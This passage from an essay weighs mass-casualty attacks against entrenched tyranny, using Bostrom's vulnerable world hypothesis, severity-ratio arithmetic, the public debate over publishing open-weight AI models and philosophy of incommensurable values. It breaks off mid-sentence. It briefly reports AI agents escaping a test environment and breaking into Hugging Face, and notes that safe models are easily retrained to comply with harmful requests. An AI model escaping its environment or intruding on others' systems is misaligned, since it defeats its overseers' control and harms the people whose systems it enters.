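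A biological weapons programme is easier to hide where no legislator or journalist can ask about it, though democracies have had them too, and the United States ran one until President Nixon ended it in 1969. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme, Biopreparat, largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. Under a world tyranny, he would have had no other country to defect to.

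Censorship can also turn a small outbreak into a large one. In early 2003 Chinese officials hid cases of SARS, a new respiratory disease, until the military surgeon Jiang Yanyong revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the health minister had admitted. SARS killed fewer than 800 people, but a more contagious disease would have spread out of control in the lost weeks. Free countries sometimes censor news of outbreaks too. Wartime censors in Britain and the United States played down the 1918 influenza, which became known as Spanish flu because newspapers in neutral Spain reported it openly.

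Studies of COVID-19 offer little evidence that repression saves lives. *Worth the Sacrifice?* (Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues, 2020) found no relationship between violations of democratic standards and death rates. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* found fewer excess deaths in countries with better democracies. It attributes earlier findings in favour of autocracies to the use of official COVID-19 death counts, which miss many victims. These are correlations, and democracies also tend to have better hospitals.

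Famine is the clearest case of a danger that tyranny increases. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy. Rulers do not go hungry themselves, but where the press is free they learn of hunger early, and voters can punish them for doing nothing. During Mao's famine, which may have killed tens of millions, officials were afraid to report bad harvests and nobody could vote. Democracy protects people less well from constant malnutrition, which newspapers report less readily than famine. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary deprivation caused more extra deaths in India every eight years than Mao's famine had caused in China.

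AI might solve half of this problem. A ruler could learn of a failed harvest from sensors and satellites even if every official lied, but that knowledge would give him no reason to act.

A tyranny could also prevent some attacks, because a regime that watched everyone would probably catch most small groups before they struck. This is the strongest argument for building such a system.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

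Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one at home from common objects, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

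His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or anything as bad. The catastrophic attack, which kills 10 percent, would not meet the first test. The default condition, which describes the world today, has three features:

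- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No world body can reliably settle disputes in which countries' vital interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If a weapon of mass destruction became easy to make and one person in a million wanted to use it, the world would have about 8,000 potential attackers. Bostrom considers several ways to stop them. Keeping the method secret would fail because someone would leak or rediscover it. Threats of punishment would not deter people who don't care what happens to them. Halting all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Even halving the number of potential attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since one or a few could be enough to cause a disaster.

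That leaves policing good enough to intercept almost every attempted attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers check anything suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world output.

Bostrom thinks such a system would be needed only if a weapon were either extremely easy to use or moderately easy to use and extremely destructive. Its materials would also have to be too common to control, and there would have to be no adequate defence. If a single use could kill billions, every state would need these controls, so a world authority might have to force reluctant states to comply. Other dangers need different remedies. A technology that rewards whichever state strikes first, for example, requires agreements between states, and watching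 citizens would do little to help. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

The hardest question is when to build the system. A discovery could spread within days, but reliable surveillance would take years to set up. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and keeping most of it switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which anyone who gained control of it could use. He also concedes that surveillance could protect despots from revolt, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it "could be game over for political progress". As a safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

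That last argument depends on whether governments usually give back the powers they seize in a crisis. If they do, a country gains less by building the machinery early and risks its abuse for longer.

### Whether the cure would be worse

According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan particularly worries that fear of pandemics, climate change and AI will lead governments to adopt policies, such as widespread surveillance, that a totalitarian could take over. He also estimates that a single world state would make lasting tyranny hundreds of times as likely. In The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Max Borders argues that states have committed all the largest mass killings and that nobody can regulate the regulators. His main example, a laboratory origin for COVID-19, remains disputed, but his general point does not depend on it.

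Borders's record covers a period when small groups could not kill millions, but the hypothesis is about what happens if they can. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) challenges the hypothesis more directly. He doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Defensive technology can reduce the harm from attacks without making tyranny more likely. Better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, good masks and early detection of outbreaks would make an attack kill fewer people, whoever launched it, and a technology like an air filter gives a dictator no added power. Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and says that a period of vulnerability ends once affordable protection exists.

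But a weapon needs to work only once, so defences have to be in place everywhere before the attack. A vaccine invented in the same year as a pathogen would not protect most people if it took two more years to reach them. A defender of the hypothesis can also say that a true black ball is, by definition, one that no timely defence can stop. That is correct, but it means the case for total surveillance applies only to weapons that no other precaution can stop. For weaker threats, money spent on defence does more good than total surveillance, because it reduces both the deaths and the fear that leads people to accept a tyrant.

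### Adjusting the severities

Write *L* for the severity ratio, counting one attack as 1, and *a* for the amount by which an attack raises the chance of tyranny. The attack's severity, including the tyranny it may cause, is then

1 + *a* × *L*.

If a tyranny is as bad as ten attacks, and an attack raises the chance of tyranny by 5 percentage points, the attack's severity rises from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the severity ratio falls from 10 to 6.7. The table shows the adjusted ratio for other values, including the ratios of 29 for the one-country tyranny against the severe attack and 57 for the world tyranny against the catastrophic attack.

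| Severity ratio before adjustment | Attack adds 1 point | Attack adds 5 points | Attack adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 29 | 22 | 12 | 7.4 |
| 57 | 36 | 15 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 9.9 |

If an attack raises the probability of tyranny by 5 percentage points, its expected harm includes a twentieth of the harm of tyranny. The adjusted ratio of tyranny's harm to an attack's harm therefore can't exceed 20, however severe the tyranny. So the worse someone thinks tyranny would be, the more reason they have to prevent attacks.

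Five points is probably too high for an ordinary emergency. Suppose a democracy has a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in a normal year. A 75 percent increase in that chance adds 1.5 percentage points, or about 3 over a two-year emergency. If one eroding democracy in ten became an entrenched tyranny, the emergency would add 0.3 points to the risk of entrenched tyranny, and the attack's severity would rise from 1 to only 1.03. After an attack that killed a tenth of the population, the effect could be many times larger.

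The reverse adjustment changes the tyranny's severity from *L* to *L* + *b*, where *b* is the expected number of extra attacks, or equally bad disasters, that the tyranny would cause. If a tyranny raised the chance of one attack by the same 5 points, its severity would rise from 10 to 10.05, or half a percent. For its severity to rise by half, as the attack's did, the tyranny would have to cause five extra attacks. A regime that starved its people on Mao's scale might come close to that, but adding those deaths to *b* would count them twice if *L* already includes them. For a regime that kept its people fed and stopped small groups from attacking, *b* could be negative.

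Each outcome could also lead to the other and back again, but with *a* at 0.05 and *b* at 0.5, this loop raises the severity of each by less than 3 percent.

The link from attack to tyranny can change a policy. In the earlier example, dispersed control had a 20 percent chance of an attack and a 0.5 percent chance of tyranny, and central control had chances of 5 and 2 percent. Suppose those figures for tyranny leave out any that follow an attack, and each attack adds 5 points. The chance of tyranny becomes 1.5 percent under dispersed control and 2.25 percent under central control. By expected value, central control is now better whenever *L* is below 20, instead of 10. (Having raised the probability of tyranny, a government should not raise the severity of attacks as well, or it will count the same harm twice.)

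If each attack added 10 percentage points to the chance of tyranny, that chance would be 2.5 percent under both policies, and central control would be better however bad tyranny was. If courts and legislatures could hold the increase to 1 point, wider access would be better as long as tyranny was more than about 11 times as bad as an attack. A country with strong limits on emergency powers can therefore leave AI models in more hands with less risk of tyranny.

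## What arguments over open-weight AI assume about which outcome is worse

AI companies already choose between dispersed and central control each time they decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Once the weights are public, anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own machines, and the company can't take it back. Dissidents who need help that their government can't switch off can use the model, and so can people who want to carry out mass-casualty attacks.

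Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Anthropic screens questions to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons, and can shut down accounts. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, notes that downloaded models have no such filters. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe model to comply with harmful requests. In the same article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, makes the main argument on the other side, that open models prevent a mass concentration of power.

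The threshold calculation therefore applies to releasing model weights, with publication taking the place of dispersed control. Most public arguments are about how release changes the two risks, usually without figures, and almost none include an estimate of how much worse one outcome would be than the other.

### Amodei's ranking

Amodei comes closer than most to saying which outcome is worse. In his January 2026 essay, after discussing biological attacks, he says we should also worry about seizures of power, "likely substantially more so". He describes attacks with casualties "potentially in the millions or more" and a totalitarian state that people can't escape. But he doesn't say whether tyranny worries him more because it would be worse or because it is more likely.

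Suppose he worries about each outcome in proportion to its probability times its severity, and "substantially more" means twice as much. If the two were equally likely, tyranny would have to be twice as bad as an attack. If the catastrophic attack were 5 to 43 times as likely as the world tyranny, as the published estimates suggest, tyranny would have to be 10 to 86 times as bad. If tyranny were four times as likely as an attack, it would have to be only half as bad. Someone who thinks an attack would be worse could therefore agree with his sentence.

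In a footnote he explains why he associates tyranny with large actors and destruction with small ones. To seize power, an actor has to overcome everyone else, but a weak actor can destroy a great deal if attacking is easier than defending. This distinction helps identify who poses each risk, but it doesn't show which outcome is worse. He also lists possible tyrants "in order of severity": the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. His criteria are access to AI, existing power and a history of repression, which mainly affect how likely each actor is to succeed.

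Amodei applied his ranking to open weights in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. His "primary concern" is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression, and his "secondary concern" is attacks. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to the first concern, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its army and police. Open weights do matter for attacks, in his view, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

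On those premises, publishing a dangerous model enables attacks and prevents no tyranny, so it can't be justified, however much worse tyranny is than an attack. But Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, rather than a ban, and thinks those tests should determine whether open models carry more risk.

The July argument covers only authoritarian governments. Amodei's January list also included democratic governments and AI companies, and giving the public good models might offer some protection against them. He could reply, as he argued in January, that resisting AI-enabled tyranny takes AI as capable and as numerous as the tyrant's. People who download weights get a capable model, but not the data centres to run millions of copies.

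Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public, was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign a July letter defending open weights. Amodei answers that he opposed banning Chinese models, which would have protected American AI companies from competition. Mandatory tests would still burden developers who publish weights more than others, because they can't fix a model after release.

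### The case for publishing

The idea that openness prevents tyranny is older than this dispute. In his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail, and might concentrate power so much that society lost the gains of the Enlightenment. He considers tyranny a grave harm, but because he also thought restriction wouldn't work, he did not have to say how many deaths he would accept to avoid it.

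Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that concentration of power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else. He also said that language models gave would-be makers of biological weapons little that a search engine didn't. If he is right about the weapons, publishing weights adds almost no attacks, and is justified even if entrenched tyranny is not much worse than a mass-casualty attack. The randomised trial with beginners gives some support to his claim about weapons, but only for models of mid-2025.

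Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that the world needed open source so that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he extended the argument to governments in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that an imbalance of power between individuals and government could lead to a totalitarian state, and that the answer is to give everyone superintelligence. He argues that if only one person in a court had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today.

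The illustration fits tyranny better than it fits attacks. In a court or an election, one side's strength checks the other's. But equally good AI doesn't stop a pathogen from spreading unless its victims can also make and distribute a vaccine in time. Amodei makes this objection in his July post, and he expects defence against a new pandemic to take years even in the best case.

On biology, Zuckerberg says there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is, and that people who could already make harmful compounds have rarely caused a significant problem. "If we begin to see harmful examples emerge", he writes, the strategy should change. He doesn't say how large an example he has in mind. Based on Righetti's estimate of the deaths from an epidemic that takes hold, the first example could itself be a mass-casualty attack. Zuckerberg doesn't mention that the company couldn't then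 recall the weights people had already downloaded. His best reply is that limits on dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments would protect people regardless of which models exist, and would not make anyone the gatekeeper of AI.

Zuckerberg's one direct claim about severity is that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a "larger and longer term" national security problem than any specific issue in its development. But the United States could fall behind without anyone living under an entrenched tyranny, so he is ranking a different pair of outcomes. The headline of Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, is stronger than his text. He calls laboratories keeping powerful models to themselves the most dangerous scenario, but only in a passage about humans losing control of AI.

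Other defenders of openness also use words that sound like rankings of severity, but they don't compare an attack with a tyranny. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says the greater risk "right now" is that government restrictions on open models will harm innovation and liberty. This claim is about present conditions, and losing access to a model is far milder than an entrenched tyranny. The programmer known as antirez replied to Amodei that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks, because the first serious incident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory. This reply ranks the places where an accident might start.

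Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes both dangers seriously. His essay *Balance of Power* warns of hegemonic control and proposes mandatory diffusion of technology, according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. In a January 2025 post, he favoured decentralised defensive technology over central control, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks*. In the same post, he suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments might cut the world's industrial-scale computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two. He does not say how much worse one outcome would be than the other, but he would accept considerable central control if the danger were large enough.

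Many on this side also gain from openness. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that every downloaded model needs a chip, usually Nvidia's, and that Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little and undercuts rivals who charge. PPC Land counts 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising". The July letter, as Microsoft (2026) published it, bases its case on American leadership, competition and control over technology.

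Meta has also been less open than the essay suggests. It had earlier withheld the weights of Muse Spark on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that in October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its frontier model, Muse Wonder, closed. A company that publishes some weights but holds back its strongest model still has more capable AI than the public does.

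### The case for restricting

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is the most developed version of the usual case for restriction. It argues that open-weight AI increases the risk of terrorism, and that AI surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". To address the first danger, governments would keep advanced chips and weights away from terrorists. To address the second, rival states would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance.

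*Superintelligence Strategy* avoids ranking the dangers by proposing a separate remedy for each, but the remedies affect each other. Keeping the best weights from terrorists also keeps them from ordinary citizens. Rival states have a strong motive to stop a neighbour from dominating them but a much weaker one to stop it from oppressing its own people. Two of the paper's co-authors also had commercial interests in the subject: Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invests in AI and defence companies, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which worked for the US military. Wang warned about open weights in the paper and has since published some as head of AI development at Meta.

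The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sees the conflict more clearly. In a 2023 *Journal of Democracy* article, he warned of both catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power, and proposed a multilateral network of non-profit laboratories to develop defences against dangerous AI. This would put restricted models under several governments, though it depends on them checking one another.

Official bodies have mostly asked a narrower question than which outcome is worse. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. It based this on marginal risk, meaning how much open weights add to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. Marginal risk is a good measure of the change in danger, but it doesn't measure how bad a tyranny would be. NDTV reports that the White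 House's newer framework for reviewing models before release covers only the most powerful closed systems. If so, officials won't review open-weight models, which a company can't switch off after release as it can closed ones.

Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that in November 2026 Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". This goes further than Amodei, who had said in July that tests should decide the question. One of the best arguments against Princen's claim is an incident from the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI, a closed laboratory, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough.

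Much of the recent evidence on both sides concerns hacking. In late September, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Amodei himself considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and easier to defend against. Hugging Face's experience is therefore weak evidence that openness would help against a pathogen, and GLM-5.3's hacking skills are weak evidence that the model could help someone cause 100,000 deaths.

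If open models catch up with closed ones within months, a company that withholds a model delays attackers only briefly, unless every developer does the same. A few months of exclusive access might matter far more to someone planning a coup, who needs an advantage only long enough to win.

### Same severity, opposite policies

The table shows what each argument assumes about release, and the severity ratio at which publishing would be better on those assumptions.

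| Argument | Effect of publishing on attacks | Effect on tyranny | Ratio at which publishing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | Almost none | Lowers the risk | Almost any |
| Zuckerberg, 2026 | Lowers the risk in the long run | Lowers the risk | Any |
| Buterin, 2025 | Depends on how fast defences improve | Lowers the risk | He gives no figures |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Raises the risk | Not stated | Impossible to derive |
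| Amodei, July 2026 | Raises the risk, if tests confirm it | None | No ratio is high enough |
| The invented example | Adds 15 points | Removes 1.5 points | Above 10 |

LeCun and Amodei could agree that tyranny is fifty times as bad as an attack and still disagree about every release, if they disagreed about how publishing a model affects each risk. Zuckerberg and someone who feared attacks more than tyranny could agree to publish, if both believed that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Better estimates of how publishing affects each risk would therefore do more to resolve the dispute than a debate about which outcome is worse.

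*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that people who can't get a restricted AI model look for a substitute, which they steal, buy or build. In its baseline, well-funded adversaries take a little over a year on average to get one, and ordinary defenders take about 1.4 years. At these rates, 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute after a year. Publishing the restricted model at the start would also give access to the other 39 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders.

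That favours openness until the model includes opportunistic attackers, the disturbed loners in Amodei's argument. They have almost no substitutes for a published AI, so they gain nearly the full benefit from its publication. Whether publishing is better then depends on how many of them would use the AI to kill, and on the social value of catastrophic outcomes, which Commey takes as an input.

### Recoverable at what size

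Zuckerberg's plan to adjust after seeing harmful examples assumes that society can adjust. That assumption is reasonable for an attack that kills 10 million people, since the world's population would recover within weeks, but it is less reasonable for one that kills 800 million and wrong for one that kills everyone.

The larger the attack, the more publishing has to reduce the risk of tyranny to offset the added risk of attack. Suppose a harsh one-country tyranny lowers each subject's life satisfaction by one point. If publishing raises the risk of the severe attack by one percentage point, it has to lower the risk of that tyranny by only 0.035 percentage points. If it raises the risk of the catastrophic attack by the same amount, it has to lower the risk of tyranny by 2.8 percentage points, eighty times as much. For an attack that killed everyone now alive, the required reduction would be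 28 percentage points, even without counting later generations.

Amodei's phrase "in the millions or more" is just as vague, since it covers everything from the severe attack to extinction, and his essay discusses possibilities at both ends. Someone who pictures the lower end could reasonably publish weights that someone who pictures extinction would withhold.

### Correctable by whom

Those who favour restriction have a strong argument from reversibility. A company that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but it can't withdraw a published one. Commey's baseline therefore applies a one-time penalty for irreversibility to open weights and none to controlled access. He recognises that control can also bring lasting losses, including political capture, and he varies the figure in other runs. Setting the penalty for controlled access to zero amounts to assuming that somebody can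 always undo the control.

A board of directors, a court, a legislature, or a rival company that publishes an equally good model could check the holder of a restricted model, but only while it has power over that holder. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that good intentions "are not a governance system". He is right that a promise to publish later is worth little if only whoever made it can enforce it. Defenders of restriction can answer that elected governments control dangerous things such as nuclear weapons and pathogen stocks without becoming tyrannies. But those governments still depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and AI might remove that check.

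One compromise is to give a model to selected defenders first and publish it on a fixed date. In Commey's analysis, defenders get a head start only if they finish preparing before adversaries find a substitute and before publication. If defenders needed six months on average and adversaries found substitutes at his baseline rate, the chance of a head start would be 52 percent with publication after six months, 64 percent after one year and 68 percent after two. The second year would add little protection against attacks but double the time in which only a few people had the model.

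## Whether a single scale can measure both

Every threshold in the argument over open weights depends on a severity ratio, the number of attacks that would be exactly as bad as one entrenched tyranny. Such a ratio exists if deaths, money, WELLBYs or lost future value can measure both outcomes. Some philosophers would say the two may be too different for any common measure. Others think people can compare very different things, but only roughly, as a critic might compare a composer with a sculptor.

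### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it captures | What it omits | The judgement it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Killing by a regime or by attackers | Everything a regime does to people who survive it | Which famine deaths to blame on the regime |
| Money | What people would pay to avoid either harm, or accept as compensation | People too poor to pay, and people not yet born | Whose income sets the price |
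| WELLBYs | Shorter lives and worse ones | Subjection that people have stopped minding | The neutral point, and whether small losses add up |
| Lost future value | Permanent losses | Nearly all the harm of a disaster that ends | How good the future would have been |
| Bostrom's grid | How many people a danger reaches and how badly it affects each | Differences between dangers in the same box | That death and lifelong oppression belong together |

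Deaths are the easiest of these to check, but they leave out repression. Measuring in money makes the estimated harm of a tyranny depend on where it happens. Using the price that respondents in urban China put on free elections, instead of the American price, would cut the estimated cost of abolishing elections for people with American incomes by more than three-quarters. WELLBYs come closest to a fair comparison between a one-country tyranny and an attack, but they miss the lack of freedom that Pettit sees in even a contented subject of a mild dictator.

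Lost future value is a useful measure only for the largest outcomes. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, the future holds at least 10 quadrillion lives. He assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it happens. The severe attack's 10 million deaths are a billionth of that total. The loss from a one-country tyranny that ends after a century is also a tiny share, so this measure is nearly useless for comparing the two.

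The catastrophic attack can still get a high score if it might do permanent damage. An author at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving believes events that could kill a large share of humanity threaten humanity's long-run potential about as much as extinction events do, or more. But on that reasoning, most of the attack's score comes from a guess about whether the survivors would recover, and very little from the 800 million deaths.

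Bostrom's grid sorts dangers into categories without giving them numbers. In the 2002 version, Bostrom counts death and life imprisonment as terminal for a person, and genocide and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. Someone tortured for life under a regime of terror and someone killed in an attack therefore fall into the same category, and the grid cannot show who fared worse.

The 2013 version of Bostrom's scale adds dangers that affect many generations. Its "crushing" column covers death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, and a bracketed place beyond that is for "hellish" outcomes. Extinction and a harsh world tyranny that never ended would both fall in the box for existential risks, and Bostrom calls the different kinds of existential catastrophe comparably serious.

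The one-country tyranny does not fit the grid because it lasts for several generations in a single country, and the grid puts "local", "global" and "trans-generational" on the same axis. *A New Typology of Risks*, from the technology-ethics institute IEET, separates reach in space from reach in time to fix this. The way dangers are classified can also influence which ones people study. *Endgame Philosophy* partly blames Bostrom's narrow terms for existential-risk researchers' lack of attention to work on preventing genocide.

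### One more death

Suppose someone has thought hard about the severe attack and the one-country tyranny, and neither seems worse to her. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally bad. But if they were, the slightest worsening of either would break the tie, as a grain of sand tips a balance with equal weights. Consider an attack that kills 10,000,001 people:

1. The original attack is neither worse nor better than the tyranny.
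2. The attack with one more death is worse than the original attack.
3. The attack with one more death is not worse than the tyranny.
4. So the original attack and the tyranny are not equally bad.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, because the usual version makes one option slightly better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still would not seem better than the musical one.

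The third step is the most doubtful. A single death among 10 million may be too small a change for anyone to notice, even if an exact ranking exists. The argument is stronger if she is still undecided after 100,000 extra deaths. At some number of extra deaths she will make up her mind, and the larger that number is, the rougher her comparison. A severity ratio would still be usable for most purposes if she were undecided between 10 million and 12 million deaths, but not if the range extended to 300 million.

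Even then, she may be undecided only because she lacks information. On the earlier estimates of the harm done by repression, the tyranny could be as bad as 14 million deaths or 286 million. Her indecision is therefore weak evidence that the tyranny and the attack have no exact ranking. For stronger evidence, she would have to remain undecided after learning exactly what life under the regime was like.

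John Broome and others suggest that "worse" is vague, like "bald". On their view, one outcome may be worse than the other, or they may be equal, but nothing determines which. If they are right, research may not produce a ratio between the severity of the two outcomes, because more evidence can reduce ignorance but would not remove vagueness.

### Refusing to compare, and comparing roughly

Raz concluded from cases like the two careers that some options are incomparable, and he thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Most people would be insulted by an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, they think companionship and money are not open to exchange, and a person who doesn't see it that way isn't capable of that kind of companionship. He didn't think they see companionship as worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money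 would be acting against reason.

A citizen might feel the same about selling her vote, and might refuse to say in a survey how much extra income would make up for the loss of elections. Such a refusal differs from Rawls's lexical priority, which ranks liberty above wealth. But refusing to trade elections for money does not show that she would refuse to weigh them against 10 million lives. In the COVID-19 surveys, most people were willing to say how many lives phone tracking would have to save. The philosopher Ruth Chang also objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

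Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be "on a par", a relation different from better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal, but they can still be compared because both were clearly more creative than a bad sculptor.

Chang's argument that such things are comparable also applies to tyranny and attacks. The one-country tyranny is plainly worse than an attack that kills one person, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small difference of a single kind, such as one more death, cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If she is right, the tyranny is still comparable with the attack after ten million deaths have been added one at a time. If neither is worse and they are not equal, they are on a par.

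Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The same reasoning would show that a single grain is a heap, since removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. The objection is strong here because the argument needs ten million steps and nobody can check the middle ones.

Parity also differs from a wide margin of error. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges on a scale of value cannot represent it. An analyst who gives each outcome a range of WELLBYs and declares a tie when the ranges overlap has therefore not captured parity in Chang's sense.

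If a severe attack and a one-country tyranny are on a par, a government can presumably accept either. Amartya Sen proposed a rule of this kind, that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. But a series of choices that each follow the rule can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose a government facing the severe attack chooses the tyranny instead, then exchanges the tyranny for an attack that kills 10.1 million people, which is also on a par with it. The rule allows both choices, but the second attack is worse than the first.

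Broome thinks a person may do this if she disowns her earlier choice, and that it is puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once. Chang thinks that committing to one of two options on a par creates a reason to stick to it. Neither reply helps much when governments are choosing, because they change every few years and may not feel bound by their predecessors' decisions. Real lock-ins make the puzzle less pressing, though, because a country that had accepted an entrenched tyranny could not exchange it.

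### Worse on every count

Ranking two outcomes doesn't require a common scale if one is worse in every way that matters. A one-country tyranny lasts longer than the severe attack, takes away more freedom, rules out more ways of living and, on almost any estimate, reduces welfare more. If it also kills more people, it is worse in every way. To do that over its 50 billion person-years, the regime would have to kill an average of more than 200 people per million per year. That is about a twentieth of Rummel's middle estimate of the Soviet rate and twenty times the rate for a harsh autocracy.

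| Pair | Which is worse on every count |
|---|---|
| Severe and catastrophic attacks | The catastrophic attack |
| One-country and world tyrannies, equally harsh | The world tyranny |
| One-country tyranny and severe attack | The tyranny, if it kills more than 200 per million a year |
| One-country tyranny and catastrophic attack | The tyranny, if it kills more than 16,000 per million a year |
| World tyranny and severe attack | The tyranny, if it kills more than about 1 per million a year |
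| World tyranny and catastrophic attack | The tyranny, if it kills more than 100 per million a year |
| Catastrophic attack and extinction | Extinction, unless an end to suffering counts in its favour |
| World tyranny and extinction | Neither |

A world regime no more murderous than a harsh autocracy would kill fewer people than the catastrophic attack, so ranking the regime as worse requires weighing deaths against lost freedom or how long the regime lasts. Comparing extinction with a world tyranny also requires weighing different harms, because extinction leaves humanity no future, while a tyranny may cause far more suffering.

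Under this rule, the worse outcome must be at least as bad on every count and worse on at least one. Being "not better" on the other counts isn't enough. The philosopher Hedden shows that this looser wording produces circular rankings if outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal.

| World | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| A | Milder attack | Tyranny |
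| B | Attack | Milder attack |
| C | Milder tyranny | Attack |
| D | Tyranny | Milder tyranny |

World A is better than world B for the first country and not worse for the second, so the loose rule ranks A above B. By the same reasoning, it ranks B above C, C above D, and D above A. Together these rankings make A better than itself, so they cannot all be right.

### When moral theories disagree

For many pairs, including the one-country tyranny and the catastrophic attack, moral theories give opposite answers. Someone who finds more than one theory plausible still has to act. The simplest policy is to follow whichever theory she finds most likely, but *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) shows that the result depends on how finely she divides theories. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that welfare is what matters, but splits that confidence evenly among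 ten versions with different neutral points, and gives the other 10 percent to Hobbes's theory. Each welfare version then has only 9 percent, so she must follow Hobbes and accept any ruler who keeps the peace.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend weighting each theory by one's confidence in it, as expected value weights each outcome by its probability. The main objection is that the theories share no unit. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident in adding up welfare, which makes the catastrophic attack 2.8 times as bad as the one-country tyranny. She is 40 percent confident in a view on which the tyranny is ten times as bad as the attack. If she counts the attack as 1 under both theories, the tyranny's severity is

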